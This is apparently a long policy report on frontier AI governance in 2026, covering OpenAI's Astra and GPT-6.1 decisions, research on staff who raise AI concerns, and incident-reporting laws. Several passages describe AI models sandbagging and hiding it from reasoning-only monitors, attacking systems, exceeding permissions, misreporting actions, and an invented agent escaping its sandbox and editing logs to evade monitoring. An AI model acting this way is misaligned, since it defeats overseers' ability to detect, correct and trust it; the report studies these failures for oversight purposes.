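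Astra is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, which is where investigators would normally look for the explanation. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of around 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 2% for GPT-5.5. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. The UK institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve only those that take people less than 4 minutes.

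OpenAI also told both models to do badly on purpose on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried this secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Developers depend on honest test performance to decide whether a model has reached High or Critical, so this weakness also affects the rest of the framework.

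Monitors that can also see a model's actions did much better. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the decoy, one caught every successful attack, even when Astra tried to hide what it was doing. Deliberately poor work is harder to detect because it can look like an honest mistake, while breaking into a system leaves obvious traces. OpenAI's monitoring is therefore a better safeguard against another incident like the one at Hugging Face than against a model that hides its abilities.

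OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, argues that most of these findings come from tests in which the company told Astra to evade monitoring. Without that instruction, Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol. This is a fair point about how likely Astra is to misbehave, but OpenAI relies on alignment tests to show that weaker monitoring is tolerable, and it needs good monitoring to know how far it can trust those tests. OpenAI also found that telling Astra about a monitor, without asking it to hide anything, made it write less reasoning and sometimes escape detection by a monitor that saw only its reasoning.

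OpenAI said it wouldn't accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It didn't say where the limit was, so outsiders couldn't tell if a later model crossed it.

Transformer reported that OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" at launch. Transformer read the system card as worrying evidence of a model with dangerous hacking abilities that researchers can't understand or confidently control. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to weigh the good results against the remaining failures, Astra's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring.

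The caveat is accurate, and the facts behind it were in the card on release day. But it came after the headline claims and the decision. It would have been more useful on 1 September, when OpenAI cited the decoy result as evidence that Astra was its most aligned model so far.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to the Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the company expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. On 28 September the Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day.

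*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to GPT-6.1 doing worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its actions honestly. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model went beyond its original task without asking for further directions.

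These faults make each other worse. A user can correct an agent that oversteps and admits it, but may never find out if the agent misreports what it did. A model designed to work alone for long periods also gives people fewer chances to notice.

The concerns came from OpenAI's own tests, and Jain presented them to the public. Under the framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a release, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Jain's role shows that the safety staff's findings mattered, but not whether the staff had to overcome any resistance.

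No published threshold required OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1. The High and Critical thresholds are based on a model's capabilities, and GPT-6.1 fell short in its behaviour. OpenAI's framework covers behaviour indirectly. When a model is High or Critical in any field, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would hold even if the model tried to undermine them, for example by deceiving people. One way is to show that the model gives very few signs of deception. Bad results on deception weaken that argument, but OpenAI could have relied on another, such as closer monitoring or tighter limits on what the model could access, and still released the model.

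After the GPT-4o episode in 2025, OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a launch even when other measures looked good. GPT-6.1 is an example of this. The warnings this time were test results rather than testers' impressions, as they had been in 2025, and a worsening score is easier to defend in a meeting than a feeling that something is slightly off.

Comparing each model with its predecessor is a simple rule, and it prevents behaviour from gradually getting worse. But the result depends on how well the predecessor behaved. GPT-6 Astra had an easier comparison than GPT-6.1, because its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the decoy in more than half of its runs. A model that behaved better than Sol but worse than GPT-6 Astra would have looked like progress in July and like a failure in September, although it would have been equally dangerous to users. An absolute limit, such as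 a maximum rate of unauthorised actions, would avoid this.

Outsiders know much less about the cancelled model than about the released one. In the framework, OpenAI commits to publishing test results for major deployments, which excludes models it never deploys. The cancellation is therefore the best evidence that OpenAI will stop a release, but also the least documented. Without the test scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 was far below the bar or just under it.

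Cancelling a release also doesn't remove a model from the company's own computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI had never released. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as when it ships a model to users. Safety inside the company depends on the security rules and monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August, since customers never see what staff do with an unreleased model.

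OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That month, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Judging by the dates, cancelling GPT-6.1 delayed customers' access to a newer Astra by between a few weeks and two months. This is a short delay for avoiding a model that oversteps and misreports, and it shows why a developer with frequent releases can more easily cancel one, since the next will follow soon.

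### Whether the rules changed the outcome

One reading of these months is that the framework worked. OpenAI had defined in advance what level of hacking ability it would consider dangerous. When its tests suggested that a model had reached that level, it told the public within a day, informed the government, and stopped the work that wasn't secure enough. It then gave the model the strictest rating, although the evidence was arguable, and limited access to the riskiest abilities. It also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1.

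On a less generous reading, OpenAI only postponed a release it already intended. Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that OpenAI had said in August that it would eventually release Astra. OpenAI released it 27 days after the warning, and the break-in caused part of the delay. Axios also reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases or pausing some work, "but neither is stopping".

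The dates fit the second reading better for the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI never named a result that would have kept the model from the public. When the UK institute found a 12% attack rate and results on the monitoring tests got worse, OpenAI disclosed both and released the model. Much of the testing may have been a formality in the decision to release.

But the tests changed the conditions of the release. Without the finding of 6 August, OpenAI would have had less reason to monitor every use of Astra with tools, encrypt its stored copies, or keep its strongest hacking abilities from most customers. A capability threshold is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards, and this one did. Apart from the short instruction to halt, OpenAI had not promised that the threshold would decide whether a Critical model should exist.

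OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 is better evidence of restraint, because the company gave up something it had planned to sell, but it is weaker evidence for published rules, because they didn't include the standard the model failed to meet. OpenAI's managers applied a sensible standard in September, but different managers, or the same ones under more pressure from competitors, could apply a lower one without breaking any public commitment. OpenAI wrote in a September policy statement that it would push for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how AI development should slow or stop.

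## What staff who raise AI concerns report about metrics and authority

Most of the cases so far became public because something went wrong or because a company chose to publish. Outsiders never hear about the ordinary doubts about AI systems that come up in meetings. Since 2019, researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who raise such doubts. Many work on what companies call responsible AI, which covers fairness, privacy, explainability and safety. Although few of them deal with biological weapons or hacking, they also have to turn concerns into decisions.

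### Three early studies

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Eleven did responsible-AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. Their organisations usually acted only under outside pressure, such as damaging news coverage. Most interviewees said they had no metric that captured what their work achieved, and some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones.

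*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mainly with people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The researchers found that product teams were usually friendly to these workers but often didn't act on their advice. They attributed this to launch deadlines, the demand for metrics and constant reorganisations, which left individuals to take personal risks whenever they objected.

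In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers about any ethical concern they had ever had at work. They received 115 survey responses in 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Many engineers knew what was wrong but lacked the power to change it. Engineers could often get a bug fixed, but had much less success when they questioned a feature, a product or the company's whole business.

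### What has changed since

The broadest update, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. Since about 2023, more companies have created dedicated responsible AI jobs, made fairness tests routine and written internal policies. Yet more than 120 of the studies mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Review boards remain rare and often lack clear authority.

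*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews in several countries, found that fairness often received lower priority than delivery deadlines, missing features and the model's effectiveness. In *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 experts and described how competing interests and a lack of power lead these experts to settle for a good-enough evaluation.

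This research is good evidence that certain problems exist, but it can't show how common they are. The interview studies in the review had 27 participants on average, and only two of the 161 papers reported a controlled experiment. Participants also chose to take part. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The research may therefore miss both the most serious cases and the routine ones in which a manager listened and fixed the problem.

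These studies rarely include managers, so when an engineer says a manager ignored a danger, the manager may have had a good reason the engineer never heard. Deng and colleagues also note that researchers have barely studied frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace is faster and the stakes are higher.

### When a concern needs a number

An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James worked at a large company that made its money from users' engagement. His team wanted to slow some activity on the platform to make its AI products more responsible. To persuade the company, the team had to show that doing nothing would lose more money than slowing that activity. James never saw evidence that strong during his internship, and the company's data systems weren't built to produce it. Without it, the company kept pursuing engagement.

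The company's metric was an obstacle here, partly because engagement is much easier to measure in a trial than rare harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company tests a limit on 100,000 users and compares them with 100,000 others. Average daily use is 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, and the limit cuts the average by 2%. That drop is over three times the trial's standard error, so managers would see it clearly. Suppose the limit also halves a serious harm, from 5 cases per 100,000 users to 2.5. In about 23% of such trials, the group with the limit would still have at least as many cases as the other group, so managers could not rely on one trial to show the reduction in harm.

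Demanding a number can also end a discussion too soon. When ethics workers recommended tools that compare a model's performance across groups of people, engineers asked what score they had to reach ("Is it 80%? 85%?"), but often no law or agreed standard set one. Deng and colleagues describe an earlier study in which practitioners ran all the fairness metrics in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to justify the model.

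Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* that quantifying ethics work makes it look legitimate but sidelines what people know from experience. A user harmed by a system's mistakes may have the best evidence of a fault but no way to express it as a score.

Measurement can also help the person raising the concern. Product teams often told Dave, another of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, that his suggestions would make their models less accurate, but in his experience they didn't. Comparing a model's accuracy before and after his changes could have settled the objection.

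### Reviews that come too late

Several people told Ali and colleagues that product teams consulted them only after training a model, shortly before release. Leaders had already set the launch date, often to beat investors' expectations. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams would answer that they had no time and had to launch.

Late reviews change the decision even if everyone is honest. Suppose a fault would cause $5 million of harm, and fixing it costs $10,000 at the design stage or $1 million just before launch. By the rule p > C/(eL), and assuming the fix removes all the harm, the early fix is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 0.2%, and the late fix if it is above 20%. A reviewer who thinks the chance is 5% could therefore justify the fix at the design stage but not just before launch.

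The review then easily becomes a formality. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation. One team filled in its risk assessment templates after the fact, only to show clients that it had complied. A data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another, when asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none.

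A longer form would not have helped, because the organisation's governance team had already written step-by-step instructions, coached the data scientists and brought in outside researchers. In a separate experiment with 29 practitioners, Nahar and colleagues tested AI-generated stories about surprising and severe harms that each participant's own system might cause. People who saw these stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. But the experiment measured attention on the day, so it can't show whether anyone later changed a product.

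### Persuading without authority

Ethics workers could rarely order a change, so they had to persuade people to make one. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Dave found out who had the most influence on a team before presenting his results. Ayesha needed engineers' time but couldn't ask for it too often without damaging her relationship with them.

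Raising a concern works best when it happens to match a business interest. One researcher interviewed by Widder and colleagues worried that a system for identifying faces would enable surveillance. He persuaded his managers to build a safer system, which only checks whether two photos show the same person, by pointing out that the team had too few staff for the harder task. Another engineer reported a suspected fault in safety simulations for construction cranes. Several high-profile crane accidents had made everyone nervous, and the company wanted the simulation results to be right, so it accepted them as evidence, investigated and found a data entry error.

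The same engineer had the opposite experience on an insurance project. A client wanted software that rounded down homes' coordinates when deciding whether they qualified for insurance, which would have wrongly excluded some people. The engineer suggested a third answer, "maybe", for homes near a boundary, so that someone could check them. The client said she didn't care. His manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, and he resigned.

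Formal authority would make the outcome of raising a concern depend less on luck and charm. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) draws on interviews with six German officials at six agencies. Staff responsible for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility there have significant power, including the right to veto projects. At a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues, several groups wanted people at many levels to have a similar veto over AI systems that nobody could overrule.

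A veto also has drawbacks. Someone whose only job is to prevent harm has little reason to care about a useful project that never happens, and giving many people an absolute veto would stop a lot of harmless work. A company could instead let any reviewer pause a launch for a few days while someone outside the product team decides. That would protect against the kind of answer the insurance client gave without letting one objector make the final decision.

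### Reorganisations that break the escalation path

James had three bosses in three months. Each change cut him off from people who knew what the company had already tried, so he risked repeating old projects. An ethics worker can spend a year learning which manager will listen, then lose that escalation path in a single reorganisation.

James thought the company reorganised itself the way it would adjust a website, making a small change whenever it might slightly improve a metric. Such a metric is an obstacle because it leaves out the harm done by breaking up working relationships. Each reorganisation can look like an improvement while the company gradually loses the people who know where concerns should go.

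Organisations also lose responsible-AI staff relatively easily. Deng and colleagues report that responsible-AI teams are often severely understaffed, and that their design, policy and user-facing jobs are frequently insecure. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had left their organisations within about a year.

### Power's account of audit

The accounting scholar Michael Power offered a more general explanation in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. He studied how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. An auditor often can't judge directly whether a doctor treats patients well, so the auditor checks whether the hospital has procedures and keeps records. The hospital then spends more effort on whatever an auditor can check. The audit reassures everyone, even though it may have revealed little about the treatment.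 Power called such audits "rituals of verification", and noted that people tend to respond to a failed audit by demanding more auditing.

In AI interviews by Ali and colleagues, a director they call Siva said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company reviewed launches and had launch metrics. He also said the company was well managed, so such issues "rarely surface". Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The launch metrics reassured him, but he probably learned very little about bias from them.

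Law can strengthen this incentive. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates committees and documents without changing what it does. They cite research on employment discrimination and privacy law showing that courts may accept such procedures as evidence of good faith. A review could therefore help protect a company legally even if it never changes a product.

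A simpler explanation is that reviewers have too little time. Many practitioners in the studies feared that their work was becoming box-ticking because they lacked staff and money. If they are right, a larger budget would produce better reviews, whereas on Power's account it might produce more paperwork. Nahar and colleagues' field study supports Power's account, since data scientists there did the minimum even with plenty of support. But the study covered only one organisation, and those data scientists didn't see why the work mattered. A company can test its reviews by counting how many launches they changed in the past year. If they changed none, either the products were all fine or the reviews are a formality, and planting a known fault would help to show which.

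### The case for metrics

Metrics let managers compare concerns. A manager with twenty reported problems and three free engineers has to rank the problems, and without a common measure, the concerns of the most senior or persuasive person tend to get priority. Several of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said that people listened to their concerns because of their own seniority. A measured failure rate gives a junior tester evidence that a vice president can't easily dismiss as a matter of taste.

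Metrics also outlast informal warnings when people leave. An automated test keeps running at every release after its author has changed jobs. In one study that Deng and colleagues describe, a team kept poor records of how it had chosen its metrics, which made the results ambiguous and hard to explain. Some companies now include good documentation in employees' performance targets.

Outsiders who have the test and the data can also check a number by rerunning the test, but they can't check someone's unease that way. Even the ethics workers who suffered from metrics wanted metrics of their own. Dave received early advice that if the chief executive made fairness one of the company's main targets, it "would have just changed everything". That target would also have given teams a reason to game the fairness score.

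The sensible compromise is for companies to investigate when a metric looks bad, but not to end an investigation just because a metric looks good. Widder recommends "humble" technical practices, which make clear what a measurement can't capture. Companies can also record how often people's judgements prove right. OpenAI apparently had no such records for its GPT-4o testers.

### Protection for people who speak up

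Staff who object can put their jobs and careers at risk. An engineer in the aid sector told Widder and colleagues that, after he raised a concern, a director said he couldn't fire him but that his career there was "pretty much over". Interviewees also described colleagues on work visas who would have to find new jobs quickly or leave the country if they lost theirs. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to become a whistleblower one day and saw no protection for himself.

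Ultimatums sometimes worked. An engineer on hospital software told his manager that he would rather be fired than release a rushed update that might harm patients, and the company reconsidered. But that risk is easier to take with savings or another job offer. In a 2024 survey of 421 developers, 74% said they would build a feature that restricts certain freedoms, such as one that surveils citizens, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The 74% figure suggests that a company can't count on its engineers to refuse, although answers to a hypothetical question don't show what people would really do.

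An anonymous channel removes some of the risk of reporting, but if only four people have seen a test result, managers can guess who reported it. An anonymous reporter also can't easily answer questions, so the channel suits documented facts better than hunches. Someone also has to be responsible for acting on reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 AI developers, and nine got 25% or less for defining who owns the risks.

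Staff may hold back even when an outside reviewer asks them directly. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that a release or a rise in the company's value rewards all employees together, so an honest answer may cost a person's colleagues money. Employees may also fear breaking a confidentiality agreement. The paper suggests private interviews, anonymous surveys, a clear explanation from management of what staff may share, and bonuses for compliance. However, the bonuses could discourage people from reporting failures if managers tie them to a clean record.

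Two proposals would give objectors a way to reach people outside the company. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that developers record each major decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. A supervisor would see the whole record, and the public would see a summary without the challengers' names. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators working inside a developer take a serious finding first to a senior safety employee, then to an independent body and, in exceptional cases, to the government. The paper acknowledges that developers may not agree to the steps outside the company while such assessments are voluntary.

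Whistleblower law helps if it covers the people likely to discover risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that existing protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, although private companies build most of the leading models. Extending protections to contractors would improve accountability but require more reporting channels and legal work. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The Act does not protect contractors, so one who finds that an unreleased model can help a beginner grow a virus would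 have to rely on other laws.

There is little public evidence on whether people use these protections. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees collected documents about a project he thought would break the law and planned to take them to the FBI, but never did. The California act requires the attorney general to publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year, starting in 2027. A low number of reports could mean that staff have few serious concerns or that they don't trust the channel. An anonymous survey asking employees whether they had kept a safety concern to themselves would help show which.

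## Written escalation rules in company frameworks and law, and whether they work

An employee with a concern is in a stronger position if the company has written down who must deal with it and by when. Frontier safety frameworks are the obvious place for such rules. California, New York and the European Union have also written rules on which AI incidents developers must report to the authorities.

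### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025 and later revised, is a detailed attempt to work out what these documents commit companies to. Researchers at SaferAI scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% for substantial detail. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than optional ones ("we may consider").

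The overall scores are weighted averages. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard. But a company that copied the best existing rule on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Companies could therefore improve their governance rules a lot by adopting one another's.

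Four of the governance criteria bear directly on how a concern becomes a decision.

| Criterion | Best score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Go/no-go protocol: when a model may proceed, and who decides | 75% (Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI) | Ten of the 12 scored at least 50%. Cohere and xAI scored 10% |
| Risk owners: named people responsible for particular risks | 75% (Microsoft) | Anthropic and NVIDIA scored 50%. Seven companies scored 10% or less |
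| Management committee dedicated to risk | 90% (G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates) | Meta scored 25%. The median was 0% |
| Escalation procedures | 75% (NVIDIA) | Anthropic, G42 and xAI scored 50%. Five companies scored 10% or less |

Most companies have written rules for deciding on a release, but few name who is responsible for a risk before then. A tester worried about a model's biological risks may have to work out whom to tell, and several managers can each assume that another is dealing with the problem. Microsoft names its risk owners but was among the five companies with almost nothing on escalation. Its staff therefore have someone to tell, but its framework doesn't specify what that person must do.

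Companies score well on the escalation criterion mostly by having emergency plans. NVIDIA did best because it promises regular safety drills, and Anthropic got its 50% for procedures such as pausing training and restricting access. These plans help once people agree there is an emergency, but they are less useful for a tester's unease about GPT-4o, or for OpenAI's alarm of 27 June 2026, when staff had to decide whether anything was wrong.

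The frameworks also offer little support to people who disagree with management. Seven companies scored 10% or less for having anyone whose role is to challenge management's decisions. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

### What the scores leave out

The researchers scored only published text, so a company with careful but unpublished procedures would score badly. A company could score well while ignoring its own promises, and they cite xAI as an example because it released Grok 4 without a system card although its framework committed it to sharing test results. The researchers also checked whether a rule existed but not whether it was good, so a company could score well for a clear capability threshold even if it had set the threshold far too high.

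Even a good document may be a poor guide to how a company makes a particular decision. OpenAI, for example, scored 75% for its go/no-go protocol and 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, but both mainly concern releases, not alarms during a test like the one in June. The researchers had no data on how companies handled real warnings, so they couldn't show that a higher score leads to better decisions.

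The scores also involve judgement. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall and had the best score for a risk committee. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them for bias.

Some of the results are out of date because the researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic rewrote in 2026. The rewrite weakened some commitments but strengthened some of the oversight, so the governance score could rise or fall.

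The researchers compared two versions of xAI's framework. In February 2025 the company committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Unlike Anthropic, it gave no clear reasons for the changes. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company relaxed a rule because it learned something or because it wanted more freedom.

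### A framework written to meet the law

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The document is the framework that California law requires and a public summary of the framework OpenAI needs under the EU's code. The Preparedness Framework remains a separate document.

OpenAI's new framework outlines an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff assess whether the event is an AI safety incident, decide how severe it is and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams then contain the problem and investigate its cause, scope and effects. OpenAI also checks whether any law requires it to report the incident.

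This is a sensible sequence, and it can start with an employee's concern as well as an automated alert. The plan also covers incidents too minor to report by law. But the public outline doesn't include the severity levels, a time limit for the first assessment, the name of anyone who can stop a system, or the default action while staff investigate. The internal plan may cover all of this. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has since set a deadline and a default for automated alarms. A plan that accepts reports from employees also needs a way to connect them, since what OpenAI's staff noticed in May didn't reach the people who led the response in July.

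OpenAI makes two of its companies responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. This identifies the company a regulator would fine, but not the person a tester should call. The framework improves on xAI's practice in one respect, since OpenAI promises to publish the reasons for any material change within 30 days.

OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, but it gives this as an example and doesn't promise to do it again. Developers have a legal reason to prefer such wording, because California can fine them for breaking their own frameworks, and a specific promise is easier to break than a vague one. The Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development of some Critical models doesn't appear in the legal document, so California might find it hard to fine OpenAI for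 breaking its framework if the company ignored that instruction, though the state can also penalise false or misleading statements. Anthropic has had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025.

### The reporting duties compared

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of it and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

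In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Signing is voluntary but gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reportable incident** | Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury. Developers lose control of a model, causing death or injury. A catastrophic risk causes harm. A model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The same four kinds | Death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach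 of duties that protect fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and stolen weights |
| **Deadline** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death and 15 for the rest |
| **Who is told** | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
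| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |

In both states, a catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. The New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) excludes tests designed to provoke deception from the deception clause.

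California's reporting deadline, in the text reproduced by CounselStack, runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), the deadline can start as soon as the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if nobody has concluded that one did. Under New York's rule, a developer therefore gains less by investigating slowly.

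Both states also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But this rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have happened. If a model has put people in danger but has not yet hurt anyone, only the deception clause could bring the event under the rule.

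For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $900 million in the EU and $1 million in California. If managers expect bad publicity from a report to cost $20 million, the California fine alone gives them no financial reason to report. They may still report because they want to obey the law or fear lawsuits if the incident comes out later. McGuireWoods (2025) notes that only California's attorney general can enforce the law. In New York, *§ 1427. Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026) limits the penalties to developers whose revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but don't face these fines if they fail to.

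Both states exempt individual reports from their public records laws, so the public will learn little about them. California will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated team to enforce New York's law on 17 November 2026, and that developers can already register with the new office.

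### One invented incident under three sets of rules

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer uses its latest model, which it also sells in the United States and the EU, for routine coding. On 1 March an agent leaves its sandbox and edits a log so that the company's monitor won't detect this. The agent then breaks into a German firm that runs booking systems for hospitals. The hospitals postpone appointments for two days, nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $3 million. An engineer sees the altered log on 2 March. The company establishes what happened by 9 March.

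Because the agent carried out a serious cyberattack, EU rules require the developer to send an initial report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. If the developer learned of it on 9 March, the report is due by 14 March.

**California.** Nobody died or was injured, and $3 million is far below the $1 billion threshold, so only the deception clause could apply. The agent deceived its developer outside a test, to avoid monitoring. The company must judge whether this showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and must report by 24 March only if it decides that the deception did.

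In **New York**, the company faces the same question but has less time to answer it. The report is due by 12 March, or by 5 March if the altered log alone was enough for a reasonable belief.

Small changes to the story alter the answer.

| Change | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes no attempt to hide | No report required | Report within 5 days |
| The agent hides, but in a test designed to provoke this | No report required | Report within 5 days |
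| A postponed operation leaves one patient injured | Report required if losing control of the agent caused the injury | Report within 5 days |

In the states, the duty to report a given security breach may depend on whether one patient came to harm, which the developer is badly placed to know. The EU rule depends more on what the model did, which the developer can see in its own records.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without causing deaths or injuries, so the attack resembles the case in the first row. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state's law didn't cover the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake. One could argue that the deception clause applied because some agents altered records, but they were mostly trying to fool the test's scorer.

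In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a tougher bill two years earlier, ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, the state set out its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

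### Escalation criteria tried on ten real incidents

Invented cases can expose gaps in a rule, but real incidents better show whether those gaps matter. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria based on AI law and on rules from public health, finance and other fields. It applies them to ten incidents and compares the results with the wording of SB 53 and the EU's AI Act as of April 2026.

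The criteria are a sequence of questions that sort each incident into one of three categories: "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if other countries should know about it or may need help, and "discard" otherwise. The first questions are whether AI helped cause the incident and whether an exclusion applies, such as one for military use. The next is whether the model assisted with a weapon of mass destruction, someone stole its weights, or the developer lost control. If so, the incident goes straight to "escalate", even if nobody has been hurt. The later questions cover links to similar incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

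The researchers worked through each case as a tabletop exercise, asking which question would have triggered action and what evidence was available at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer changed.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Chinese state-sponsored hackers using Claude; sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
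| Alert (2) | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting systems; OpenAI's decision not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account |

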